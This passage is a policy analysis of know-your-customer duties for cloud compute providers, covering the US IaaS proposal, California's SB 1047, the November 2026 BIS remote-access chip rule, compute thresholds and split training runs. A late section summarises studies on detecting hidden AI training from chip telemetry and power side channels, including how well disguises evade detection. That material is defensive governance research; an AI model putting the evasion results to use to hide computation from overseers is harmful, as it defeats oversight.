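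The coalition also argued that the company that owns the servers may have no access to a reseller's customer data. Resellers guard this data because a supplier could use it to approach their customers directly. The proposal partly avoids this problem for ordinary identity checks, since the reseller does the checks and the US provider collects a description of the reseller's identity-check programme. The objection is stronger for AI training, because a foreign reseller's report would give the provider the customer's name, contact details and training plans.

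It was also unclear when a company stopped being a reseller. A firm that rents servers and uses them to run an accounting application is selling a different product. The coalition asked Commerce to say explicitly that such firms weren't resellers.

The critics disagreed about whether providers could comply with the training-report requirement. The coalition said providers had no means of monitoring customers' workloads and should be able to rely on what customers told them. The Chamber thought providers could normally see how much computing power a customer used, on which chips and over what period, but not the customer's training methods or security practices. It proposed requiring a report only when a foreign customer used a set amount of computing power, such as 10^26 operations, on export-controlled chips within about three months. This would exclude a company that reached the same total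 slowly through other work. The Chamber also wanted to exclude fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model, and to cover only customers from countries of concern.

The Chamber's position is more convincing, because it fits what providers told Heim and colleagues about the data they already collect. It would also have given Commerce a workable rule, since a provider can count chips and hours but would struggle to judge from outside whether a partly trained model could help with social engineering.

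Both groups doubted that identity checks would stop hackers, who can use stolen identities or hijack someone else's account. They cited a 2023 report by a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications, which found that the checks described in the 2021 order were unlikely to reduce abuse. The committee consisted of industry executives and said nobody had briefed it on rigorous studies of the policy's trade-offs. Its finding also concerns cyberattacks, so it provides little evidence about how the checks would affect a developer that needs a large cluster for months. Commerce had no strong evidence either, and admitted it lacked the data to put a monetary value on the rule's benefits.

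The coalition also argued that Commerce couldn't legally define a "large AI model" later without inviting public comment, because the definition would decide who had to report. The Chamber asked how the reports could be compatible with the Stored Communications Act, which limits when providers may give customer records to the government. It also feared that European governments would see the rule as American surveillance and favour European cloud companies.

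### What remains of the federal proposal

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, ending the instruction to require reports on AI training. He left his own Executive Order 13984 in place, so the instruction to verify foreign customers and the power to impose special measures remained.

Commerce would probably need a new order or another law to bring those reports back, since the 2021 order doesn't mention AI. The position of foreign resellers is less clear. The 2021 order covers people who sublease IaaS, which might support some checks on a reseller's customers, but the explicit duty to make foreign resellers verify their customers came from the revoked order.

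Commerce doesn't seem to have issued a final rule by late 2026 or formally withdrawn the proposal, though the direct evidence is fairly thin. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted, but relies on a copy from March 2025. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a law firm's overview of Commerce rulemakings, names two withdrawn proposals, neither of them the IaaS rule. Restrictions on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), but they are export controls and don't turn the 2024 proposal into law.

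### California's SB 1047

California's Senate Bill 1047 was mainly about AI developers, but it also placed duties on anyone operating a "computing cluster". The bill defined this as a set of machines, connected directly or through one another by data centre networking of more than 100 gigabits per second, that could be used to train AI and had a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. The numbers matched those in Executive Order 14110, but the bill dropped the order's condition that the machines be in one data centre.

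An H100 can theoretically perform about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, so the test required roughly 100,000 of them. About 50,000 would be enough at 8-bit precision, which is less exact but faster. The bill didn't specify which precision to use. The production cluster with 504 B200 chips would easily pass the networking test but have only about 1 percent of the required capacity at 16-bit precision.

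The operator's duties began when a customer used enough computing power to train a "covered model", generally one that needed more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in computing. The operator needed written procedures to obtain the customer's identity, business purpose, payment details, email address and telephone number. It also had to assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model. Before the customer used that much computing power again, the operator had to validate the information and repeat the assessment.

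The operator had to log the internet addresses from which the customer used the cluster, keep records of its compliance for seven years, and show them to California's attorney general on request. The bill applied equally to American and foreign customers. Unlike the federal identity checks, it required the operator to ask about the customer's purpose, but it didn't require the operator to identify beneficial owners, so a shell company with a plausible business plan might have passed.

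Operators also had to be able to promptly shut down all the resources a customer was using to train or run its models. This is more practical than blocking one particular model, which Heim and colleagues considered infeasible, but it wouldn't stop a copy of the model from running at another provider.

The cluster test excluded some clusters that were large enough to train a covered model. The 16,000 H100s that Meta used for Llama 3 had only about 16 percent of the required capacity at 16-bit precision. Running at 40 percent of their theoretical speed, they could complete 10^26 operations in about six months. A provider renting out a cluster of that size could have hosted the training of a covered model without checking the customer.

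Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He was criticising the bill as a whole, not the customer checks in particular.

A year later he signed a successor, SB 53, which dropped all of SB 1047's duties for cluster operators. Under SB 53, a company that rents out chips doesn't have to identify its customers or be able to shut them down. Large developers must publish safety frameworks, and developers of frontier models must report serious incidents and may not retaliate against whistleblowers. The law still uses 10^26 operations to define a frontier model, and it revived SB 1047's plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

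## What does the US remote-access rule of November 2026 require, and whom in Europe does it reach?

Anyone who knowingly sends advanced AI chips to a data centre outside the United States now needs a US licence if the data centre gives companies from China, or from about two dozen other countries, more computing power than about 760 Nvidia H100s provide. In the EU, the rule reaches data centres that use US-controlled chips, such as Nvidia's and AMD's, and provide more than that amount to customers with ties to those countries. Supplying chips to a European data centre without such customers requires no licence, but the supplier still has to ask whom the data centre serves.

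The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", which took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, which binds companies while BIS is still collecting comments. Comments are due by 19 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

### Renting out chips used not to count as an export

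In January 2009, BIS advised that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the Export Administration Regulations, the main US controls on goods with both civil and military uses. It repeated this advice in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that a provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", as quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). EU export law still treats cloud computing in much the same way.

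Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that, from 17 November 2023, companies needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world "to or for" a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. A Chinese company's Irish subsidiary could no longer buy H100s unless the seller had a licence. But it could still rent them abroad, including in Southeast Asia, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

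The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. In May 2025, BIS announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule and would replace it. A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that this announcement was itself a rule, so it could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The November 2026 rule repealed most of the Diffusion Rule.

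BIS also published guidance in May 2025 on warning signs that a buyer might divert chips. It encouraged exporters to look more closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, according to the National Law Review (2026). A separate policy statement warned that exporters might need a licence if they knew that a cloud provider would train models for Chinese companies and that the models would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. This left ordinary commercial rentals largely unaffected.

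The US first made customer checks a condition of some chip sales to China. A January 2026 rule required the company receiving certain licensed chips to use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to prevent unauthorised remote access (Federal Register, 2026). The November rule extended such checks to data centres in the rest of the world.

### Who needs a licence

The main provision, section 744.24 of the export regulations, covers exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. A company needs a licence for any of these transactions if it knows that the chips, or servers containing them, are going to a data centre that provides or will provide restricted companies with more than the permitted amount of computing power.

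As in the 2024 proposal, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. BIS can also notify a company that it needs a licence for a particular customer or destination. No licence exceptions apply, and BIS decides applications case by case. Case-by-case review is more lenient than the policy for direct sales to China, where BIS presumes it will refuse a licence for all but some less powerful chips.

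A data centre can also need a licence for chips it already has. If it starts using them for a restricted company and exceeds the limit, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country. The duty applies to whoever possesses the hardware or is responsible for it, even if they had no part in importing it. An operator in Marseille that bought its chips lawfully in 2025 could therefore need a US licence before accepting a new customer in 2027.

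US controls often exempt foreign-made products that contain only a small share of US parts. This rule removes that exemption, even for products assembled in Europe, when a company knows that someone will put the chips to the restricted use.

The rule covers only exported chips, so it doesn't apply to chips in the United States. It would not stop a Chinese-owned customer turned away by a Frankfurt data centre from renting chips in Virginia. American cloud companies get no exemption for their data centres in Europe.

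### Counting to 12 million

The limit is 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP". Total processing performance (TPP) measures a chip's speed by multiplying its operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, which gives a TPP of 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. At 8-bit precision, the chip is twice as fast but each operation has half as many bits, so its TPP is the same. The measure therefore avoids the ambiguity about precision in California's SB 1047.

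Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips. One H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the limit of 12,000,000. The National Law Review published the same calculation for other hardware.

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
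| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack with 72 B200 chips | 2,592,000 | 5 |

The 504-chip B200 production cluster described earlier has about 18.1 million TPP. A ten-person company that owned it might be too small to fall under NIS2, but it would need a US licence to lease the whole cluster to a restricted company.

WilmerHale calls the limit notably low. The Diffusion Rule would have let a company send each customer 26.9 million TPP, or about 1,700 H100s, a year without a licence. The computing-cluster test in SB 1047 was about 130 times higher than the new limit. The 10-megawatt figure in the May 2025 guidance also implied a much larger site, since 95 servers with eight H100s each use about one megawatt before cooling.

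The limit applies to how much capacity a customer can access, regardless of how long the customer uses it. A restricted company would exceed it by renting 800 H100s for a weekend but not by renting 700 for three years. At 40 percent of their theoretical speed, 758 H100s would need a little over a year to reach the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The rule therefore reaches many customers who are not close to training a frontier model.

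Operators can't stay under the limit by dividing a customer's chips between sites that work together. The rule adds up the chips in "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole". A digital link is enough, so 400 H100s in Frankfurt and 400 in Marseille would count together if the operator ran them as one pool. Two sites that merely have internet connections shouldn't qualify, but many cloud networks fall between these two cases.

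It is also unclear whether an operator must add up the capacity rented by unrelated restricted customers, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). If two Chinese-owned companies each rent 400 H100s at the same site, neither exceeds the limit alone, but together they do. A cautious operator would count their capacity together, since the rule refers to "companies" in the plural.

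### Parents, subsidiaries and customers' customers

A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", the countries under a US arms embargo. These include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Hong Kong counts as part of China. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 countries in the group, while Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) gives the number as 22.

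A company in Munich with a parent in Shanghai is therefore restricted, even if all its engineers and customers are German, but a German-owned company isn't restricted merely because it has a research office in Shanghai.

The preamble extends the rule to some customers with no Chinese owners. It covers data centres whose unrestricted customers train AI models for a restricted company, take part in such training, or provide models to such a company. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI in general.

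The first two cases make sense because training a model to order is a fairly obvious way around a rental ban. "Providing" a model is much broader. A French developer that sells a Chinese retailer access to its chatbot would seem to be providing a model, and it might use thousands of rented chips to serve all its customers. It is unclear whether all those chips should count toward the limit or only the retailer's share. A court might not accept the preamble's broadest reading, because a preamble has much the same status as a recital in an EU law.

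### The recommender exclusion and the 90 days

The rule excludes computing power used only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products, services or content based on users' behaviour. A Chinese-owned video app could rent 2,000 H100s in Europe to choose which clips to show, provided the chip supplier reported the customer, the capacity and the checks it had carried out to BIS. If the app used the same chips to generate clips, it would lose the exclusion.

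The exclusion may not be secure. According to Katten, the preamble conflicts with it by suggesting that data centres serving recommender systems may continue for only 90 days and then need a licence.

Data centres that already provide a "significant volume of compute power" to restricted companies have the same 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Applying by then is not enough. The rule doesn't define "significant". WilmerHale thinks BIS probably means the 12 million limit but points out that BIS doesn't say which prohibition these licences would lift. This makes it difficult for an operator to know what to apply for.

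### What suppliers must find out

To show that it lacks knowledge, a chip supplier is expected to obtain information about the data centre's customer checks and be able to give it to BIS. The checks must cover whether persons in restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any customer. The wording sets no minimum shareholding, unlike the 25 percent test in US banking rules. According to the preamble, BIS wants to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings or spin-offs.

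If the data centre won't or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about a restricted use. The supplier must then resolve the doubt before shipping, or get a licence. As under EU sanctions law, a supplier is therefore safer if it asks about customers, but the BIS rule specifies what to ask.

When a supplier ships without a licence, it must tell the recipient in writing that switching to a restricted use later would need authorisation. Jones Day adds that the notice must also say that whoever uses or transfers the chips in this way must obtain the licence. The notice makes it harder for the recipient to claim that it didn't know about the rule.

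This puts pressure on European data centre operators even where the supplier has the formal duty to collect information. An operator could refuse to discuss its customers, but it would probably struggle to buy more chips.

### One data centre in Portugal

Douro Compute, a fictional operator, has 2,000 H100s near Porto. A software company in Munich with a parent in Shanghai rents 900 of them. A reseller in Madrid leases another 600 and rents them out through its website. Douro now wants to buy 50 more servers from an American manufacturer.

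**The data centre.** The Munich company's 900 chips come to about 14.2 million TPP. If Douro was already serving the company on 19 November 2026, it needs a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue. Or it could cut the customer to 757 chips, as long as no other capacity counts toward the same limit. If the contract began after 19 November, the 90-day period shouldn't apply, and Douro would need the licence before providing that much capacity.

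Douro could also owe the Munich company damages for cutting it off if their contract has no clause on US export controls. The customer is a German company, and EU law doesn't prohibit renting chips to it just because its parent is Chinese. The EU's blocking statute, which prohibits European companies from complying with certain foreign sanctions, doesn't apply, because it lists US measures on Cuba and Iran but not these chip controls.

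**The chip supplier.** Before shipping, the manufacturer must ask Douro how it checks its customers and who owns them. If the manufacturer learns about the Munich company's 900 chips, it needs a licence to ship the new servers. On the rule's wording, it needs the licence even if Douro plans to use those servers only for Portuguese universities, because the test covers the whole data centre. If Douro refuses to answer, the manufacturer must treat the refusal as a sign of restricted use. If Douro had no restricted customers, the manufacturer could ship the servers with the written notice.

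The Madrid reseller's 600 chips come to about 9.5 million TPP, so no customer can exceed the limit through the reseller alone. But a customer could exceed it by renting 700 chips from Douro and 100 from the reseller, and neither company would notice unless they compared customers. The licence duty probably falls on Douro, which possesses the chips, but Douro can't tell whether it needs a licence without the reseller's information. Katten recommends contracts that prohibit restricted use and resale, with rights to audit, suspend and terminate. If the reseller owned its servers and only rented space from Douro, it would probably need the licence itself.

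Douro would also need a legal basis under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation to give individual owners' details to a supplier, which may pass them to BIS. It could share less personal data by confirming that it had checked ownership and naming only the restricted companies, though the supplier might want more.

### Capacity instead of self-service

The rule counts hardware, regardless of whether the service is on-demand. The Munich company would be treated the same whether it had ordered its 900 chips through a website or negotiated a three-year lease, and whether it used virtual machines or bare metal. The rule therefore avoids the self-service problem in NIS2, as the 2024 proposal for infrastructure providers does by other means.

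The US rule is easy to apply to the company with 5,000 accelerators in someone else's building, which could fall between NIS2's categories. If the company leases them all to a restricted company, it needs a licence, whether or not the lease is elastic.

The rule is much narrower in another respect, because it covers only ties to particular countries. A Belgian company with Belgian owners could rent 50,000 chips for a dangerous model without triggering it. The supplier would ask whether the data centre's customers had restricted owners and find that they did not. No one would have to ask about the model unless the company was training it for a restricted company or planned to supply it to one.

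The rule also affects European companies with sites in Asia, because it requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. If the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, the supplier can file monthly reports instead. A French cloud company opening a site in Singapore would therefore need a licence where an American competitor might not.

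### Does BIS have the power to do this?

BIS bases the rule on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it control exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries. WilmerHale doubts that the Act clearly covers every part of the rule, because renting out a chip is a service and the chip stays where it is. BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it explicit authority over remote access, which suggests BIS once thought it needed a new law.

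BIS has a stronger case when a supplier ships chips, because a shipment is plainly an export and BIS has long restricted exports by end use. Its case is less clear when an operator gives a new customer access to chips already installed. BIS can point to its regulations, which defined a transfer as a change in "end use or end user" within the same country well before this rule. The operator could reply that it is still the end user and still uses the chips to run a data centre.

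Courts may have few opportunities to decide this, because the 2018 act exempts most export-control decisions from the ordinary procedures for challenging federal rules. A company could still argue that BIS had exceeded its powers.

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). Two Republican and two Democratic senators backed a Senate version. The bill would let BIS regulate foreign persons' access to controlled items over the internet, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*.

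The Remote Access Security Act had not become law by 18 November 2026. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defence act, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, but the Remote Access Security Act was not one of them. If the Senate doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

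### Did the ban already exist in 2023?

BIS also claims that some rentals have needed a licence since 2023. Section 744.23, the older control, covers chips sent "for an entity" whose headquarters or parent is restricted. According to the new preamble, this includes cases where such a company is the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, with more than 50 percent of its total computing power. Holland & Knight quotes BIS as saying that the control "is not, and has never been" limited to companies that receive the chips. BIS tells companies that broke this rule to report themselves.

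The test depends on the customer's share of the data centre. Douro's Munich customer uses 45 percent of the chips, so the older control shouldn't apply. If Douro had only 1,500 H100s, the customer's share would be 60 percent, and Douro's suppliers could have a problem dating back several years. A small site with 200 H100s could also fail the test, even though it is far below 12 million TPP.

BIS's earlier conduct makes the claim hard to accept, although the words "for an entity" can be read this way, since a supplier might build a data centre for a customer that never owns the hardware. BIS had advised since 2009 that renting out computing power wasn't covered, and in its May 2025 policy statement it warned only about military and weapons-related training. If renting most of a data centre to an ordinary Chinese company was already illegal, that statement would have been an obvious place to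 say so.

BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 about the licence requirement it had introduced in November 2023, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* explains that the requirement had remained in force even though BIS wasn't enforcing the Diffusion Rule. This shows that companies needed licences to send chips to Chinese-owned subsidiaries abroad, but not that they needed them when the subsidiary only rented the chips.

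### The European response

EU institutions don't seem to have responded publicly to the remote-access rule by early December 2026. They were more concerned about the MATCH Act, one of the three bills going into the defence act, which could force the Dutch company ASML to sell fewer chipmaking machines to China. On 30 November, EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed", according to The Straits Times' *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales*. He also said there was "no leakage" from the EU's own controls, according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026).

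His objection to imposed controls would apply equally to a rule that requires a Portuguese data centre operator to seek US permission before serving a German company. But his claim about leakage is less relevant, because EU export controls don't generally cover remote access to chips.

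## At what amount of computing power should the duty begin, and can a provider measure it?

A compute provider can estimate fairly well how much computation an order allows, because it knows how many chips the customer will have and for how long. It could therefore check the customer before a large training run begins. Choosing the threshold is harder, partly because existing thresholds measure different things. A customer with 50,000 H100s has 66 times the capacity at which the November 2026 chip rule applies, but only half of what California's SB 1047 required for a cluster to count.

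### From chips to FLOP

The basic formula is:

**computation = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time**

Peak speed is the theoretical maximum number of operations a chip can perform per second, about 10^15 for an H100 at 16-bit precision. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chip achieves in practice. Chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, so 40 percent is a reasonable assumption for a well-run cluster.

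A cluster of 760 H100s, just over the limit in the US chip rule, performs about 3 × 10^17 operations per second at 40 percent utilisation. It needs about 385 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. A cluster rated at SB 1047's figure of 10^20 operations per second has about 100,000 H100s. At the same utilisation, it performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second and reaches 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days.

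| Cluster | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Time to 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 760 H100s | 385 days | 10.5 years | 53 years |
| 16,000 H100s | 18 days | 6 months | 2.5 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 3 days | 29 days | 5 months |

The last column uses Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. By that estimate, the smallest cluster the US chip rule covers would need half a century to train Grok 4. Developers rarely publish their training compute, and the largest runs of 2026 may well be bigger.

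Peak speed and utilisation are both open to argument, because peak speed depends on the numerical precision and utilisation varies between runs. Heim and colleagues wrote that 10^26 operations would take around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 percent utilisation. At 16-bit speed, that many chips would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, and about 38,000 would be enough for 10^26. If a law didn't fix the precision and utilisation, two providers could calculate quite different totals for the same order.

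Developers can check the total against a common rule of thumb, which is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (roughly, a word fragment) of training data. For Llama 3, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens, that gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The chip formula gives 3 × 10^25 for the 54 days on 16,000 H100s, which were only part of the run, so the two methods agree reasonably well. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the European Commission's research centre, recommends that developers report both estimates, since a large gap would suggest a mistake or a false declaration. A provider normally has to rely on the chip formula because it doesn't know the size of the model.

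### Four possible triggers

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | Known before the run? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total computation of a run | Large runs on any hardware | Runs divided among providers | The developer knows; the provider knows the maximum if the contract is fixed |
| Peak speed of the cluster | Customers able to train quickly | Long runs on smaller clusters | Yes |
| Chip-hours | Heavy use on a cluster of any size | Gains from faster chips | Yes for a fixed contract; otherwise only as the hours add up |
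| Contract value | Expensive deals | Cheap capacity and payment in kind | Usually |

Peak speed is the easiest measure to apply, because the provider can work it out from the order. But it doesn't reflect how long the chips are used. Under the US chip rule, 700 H100s stay within the limit even if they run for three years, in which time they could perform about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than GPT-4 took to train.

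Chip-hours reflect both how many chips a customer uses and for how long, and providers already count them for billing. Reaching 10^25 FLOP takes about 6.9 million H100-hours, but only about 3.1 million hours on the newer B200. A threshold in chip-hours would therefore become less strict with every new generation of chips. Egan and Heim avoid this by setting their threshold in total operations, which a provider can calculate from chip-hours and the type of chip.

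Contract value is the weakest of the four. At €2 to €3 an hour, 6.9 million H100-hours cost €14 million to €21 million, but if prices halved, the same money would buy twice as much computation. Some deals also bundle storage and support, or involve an investor who pays in computing credits. A high contract value is still a useful warning sign, since sales staff will notice it before anyone calculates how much computation the customer is buying.

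The timing of the AI Act's notification duty depends on what the developer knows. Erben and colleagues think that one to three weeks before the main training begins, a developer can usually be sure that a model will cross the threshold. They suggest a first notification three to four weeks before training, once the developer has decided how much computing power to allocate. A provider that leases out a reserved cluster may know the maximum computing power available to the customer months earlier. When customers buy by the hour, the provider learns their total only as they use the computing power, which is why Egan and Heim want continuous monitoring.

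### Where to set the number

Egan and Heim suggested starting the duty at the amount of computation used to train the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Only a handful of models had reached that level, and GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million to train. Egan and Heim therefore expected the duty to affect few customers, and only providers large enough to absorb the cost of complying.

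The same threshold would now cover many more customers. If the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 all ran at 40 percent utilisation, they could complete more than 12,000 computations of 2 × 10^25 FLOP a year. Most of that capacity serves a few very large companies, so the number of customers over the threshold would be far lower than 12,000, but still well more than a few.

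Egan and Heim expected the threshold to need regular review. It has to fall if it is meant to keep covering a fixed capability. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to about a third each year. At that rate, a capability that took 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would take about 7 × 10^23 three years later. A threshold meant to track the frontier has to rise instead, because the computation behind notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, according to Erben and colleagues.

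Erben and colleagues would prefer the AI Act's threshold to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any given time. They would raise it from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and review it twice a year. One of their main reasons is that regulators can thoroughly evaluate only a limited number of models.

That reason is weaker for a know-your-customer duty, because checking who owns a company is much cheaper than evaluating a model. Erben and colleagues also list customer checks as a way to find training runs that developers haven't declared, though they consider the legal authority for this unclear under the AI Act. To help find those runs, the duty has to begin at or below the threshold for declaring a model. As long as the AI Act's threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP, it seems sensible for a European duty to begin there too, since a customer spending €14 million or more on chips can probably tolerate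 a few questions about its owners.

The law would also have to set the period over which providers add up a customer's use. With no time limit, a weather service that kept 100 H100s busy would cross 10^25 FLOP after about eight years. The US Chamber of Commerce proposed counting use over about three months. Seferis and Fist assume that a developer would accept up to 18 months for a frontier run, although most take about 100 days.

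The measurement period matters as much as the threshold. A customer would need about 3,200 H100s to reach 10^25 FLOP in three months, but only about 530 to reach it in 18 months. The longer period is harder to evade by training slowly, but it would cover many more ordinary businesses.

### What a provider can see

Heim and colleagues sort a provider's information by how close it is to the customer's work. Billing records show the type and number of chips and the hours of use, and a customer can hardly falsify them. The order also shows how the chips are connected. Providers measure power consumption and traffic between servers to keep the equipment running, and some also record how busy each chip is. Providers don't normally look at the customer's code or data.

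Billing records are enough to decide whether a customer has crossed a computing threshold. A regulator interested in new models would also want to tell training apart from inference, so that it could set aside a company that rents 5,000 chips to run a chatbot and never trains anything.

To do this, Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider first list the hardware configurations that could train a frontier model. It would then ask customers who use these configurations to declare what they are doing, compare the declarations with automatic measurements, and have staff follow up unclear cases. When they wrote in 2024, there was little evidence that such measurements worked, but two studies from 2026 are much more informative.

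*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests whether a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, can detect training from readings that Nvidia chips already provide. The classifier used nine readings, including power draw, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. The data came from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, on machines with up to eight GPUs. The runs included training, inference, and unrelated work such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. The classifier told training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the other work as training.

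A 3 percent error rate can produce more wrong flags than correct ones when few customers are training models. If a provider checks 1,000 customers, of whom 20 are training models, it would correctly flag nearly all 20 and wrongly flag about 29 others. The error rate applies to 30-second samples, so watching a customer for longer should remove some mistakes, but not when an inference job looks like training all week.

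Rahman and Tajdari also tried to disguise training, improving the disguises and the classifier in turn over five rounds. On machines with several GPUs, the final classifier caught at least 99.6 percent of disguised training, even when it had not been trained on that kind of disguise. It did worst on a single-GPU disguise by someone who had studied an earlier version of the classifier, catching about 43 percent. Training is hard to hide partly because it takes about three times as much computation as inference on the same amount of text, and the extra computation uses energy.

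These results depend on readings that the customer has not altered. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud customer controls its own software but not the underlying operating system, which is true of a virtual machine. A bare-metal customer usually controls the operating system too and might be able to alter what the chips report. Since the largest customers often lease bare metal, the provider would need measurements from outside the server.

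Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested one such measurement in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. They clamped a sensor around the power cables of a single H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including on models it had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power when the chip updated the model's parameters.

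The most effective disguise tested reduced detection to between 48 and 88 percent, though adding a rule that checks for the power drop raised it to at least 98 percent. The disguises also cut training speed by 28 to 69 percent. At those speeds, a €20 million run would cost about €28 million to €65 million, and the added chip-hours would put the customer further over a threshold measured in chip-hours. This is a good reason to base the duty on billed capacity and use classification only as a supplement.

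Neither study involved a cluster of thousands of chips. Large runs may be easier to recognise because their chips have to exchange so much data, and the results on eight GPUs suggest this. But eight is far fewer than 16,000, and the models Gargiulo and Kulp recorded had at most 21 billion parameters. In early work on cases where neither the server nor the chip can be trusted, Saleh K. (2026) found in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that the time a chip takes to respond can reveal whether it is busy, but this does not yet identify what the chip is doing.

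### Runs divided among accounts or providers

A developer could stay under a threshold by splitting a training run into smaller parts, much as bank customers split large sums of cash. It might run the parts in sequence or at the same time, and use several accounts or providers.

A provider could add up all the computing power it supplies to the same customer, including companies with the same owner. Egan and Heim think providers' fraud controls already do part of this. But the provider has to know something about customers well before they reach the threshold, or it can't tell which accounts to combine. A duty that begins at 10^25 FLOP would therefore need a lighter identity check below that level.

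Someone has to compare records across providers to measure a customer's total computing use. Seferis and Fist propose that each provider report possible training runs of about 10^24 FLOP or more to a central body, which would add up each customer's computing use under an identifier without needing the customer's name. This reporting level is one percent of the 10^26 threshold they use as an example, and 1,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month. The central body would look at any customer whose combined total crossed the threshold.

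It would also look at the customer's combined computing speed, to react before the total built up. Seferis and Fist would set the speed limit so low that a frontier run below it would take three to four years, by which time the model would be out of date. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, that limit is roughly 2,000 to 2,600 H100s at 40 percent utilisation, which is much closer to the US chip rule than to SB 1047.

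Their conclusion that regulators could probably detect divided runs is based on assumptions, not an experiment. They assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training and that all of them identify their customers and share information. The first assumption is doubtful for a divided run, since smaller providers could each host a part. Egan and Heim warn that US antitrust law may restrict what information competing providers share. Providers could avoid much of that problem by reporting to a public body, but this would work across borders only if governments cooperated.

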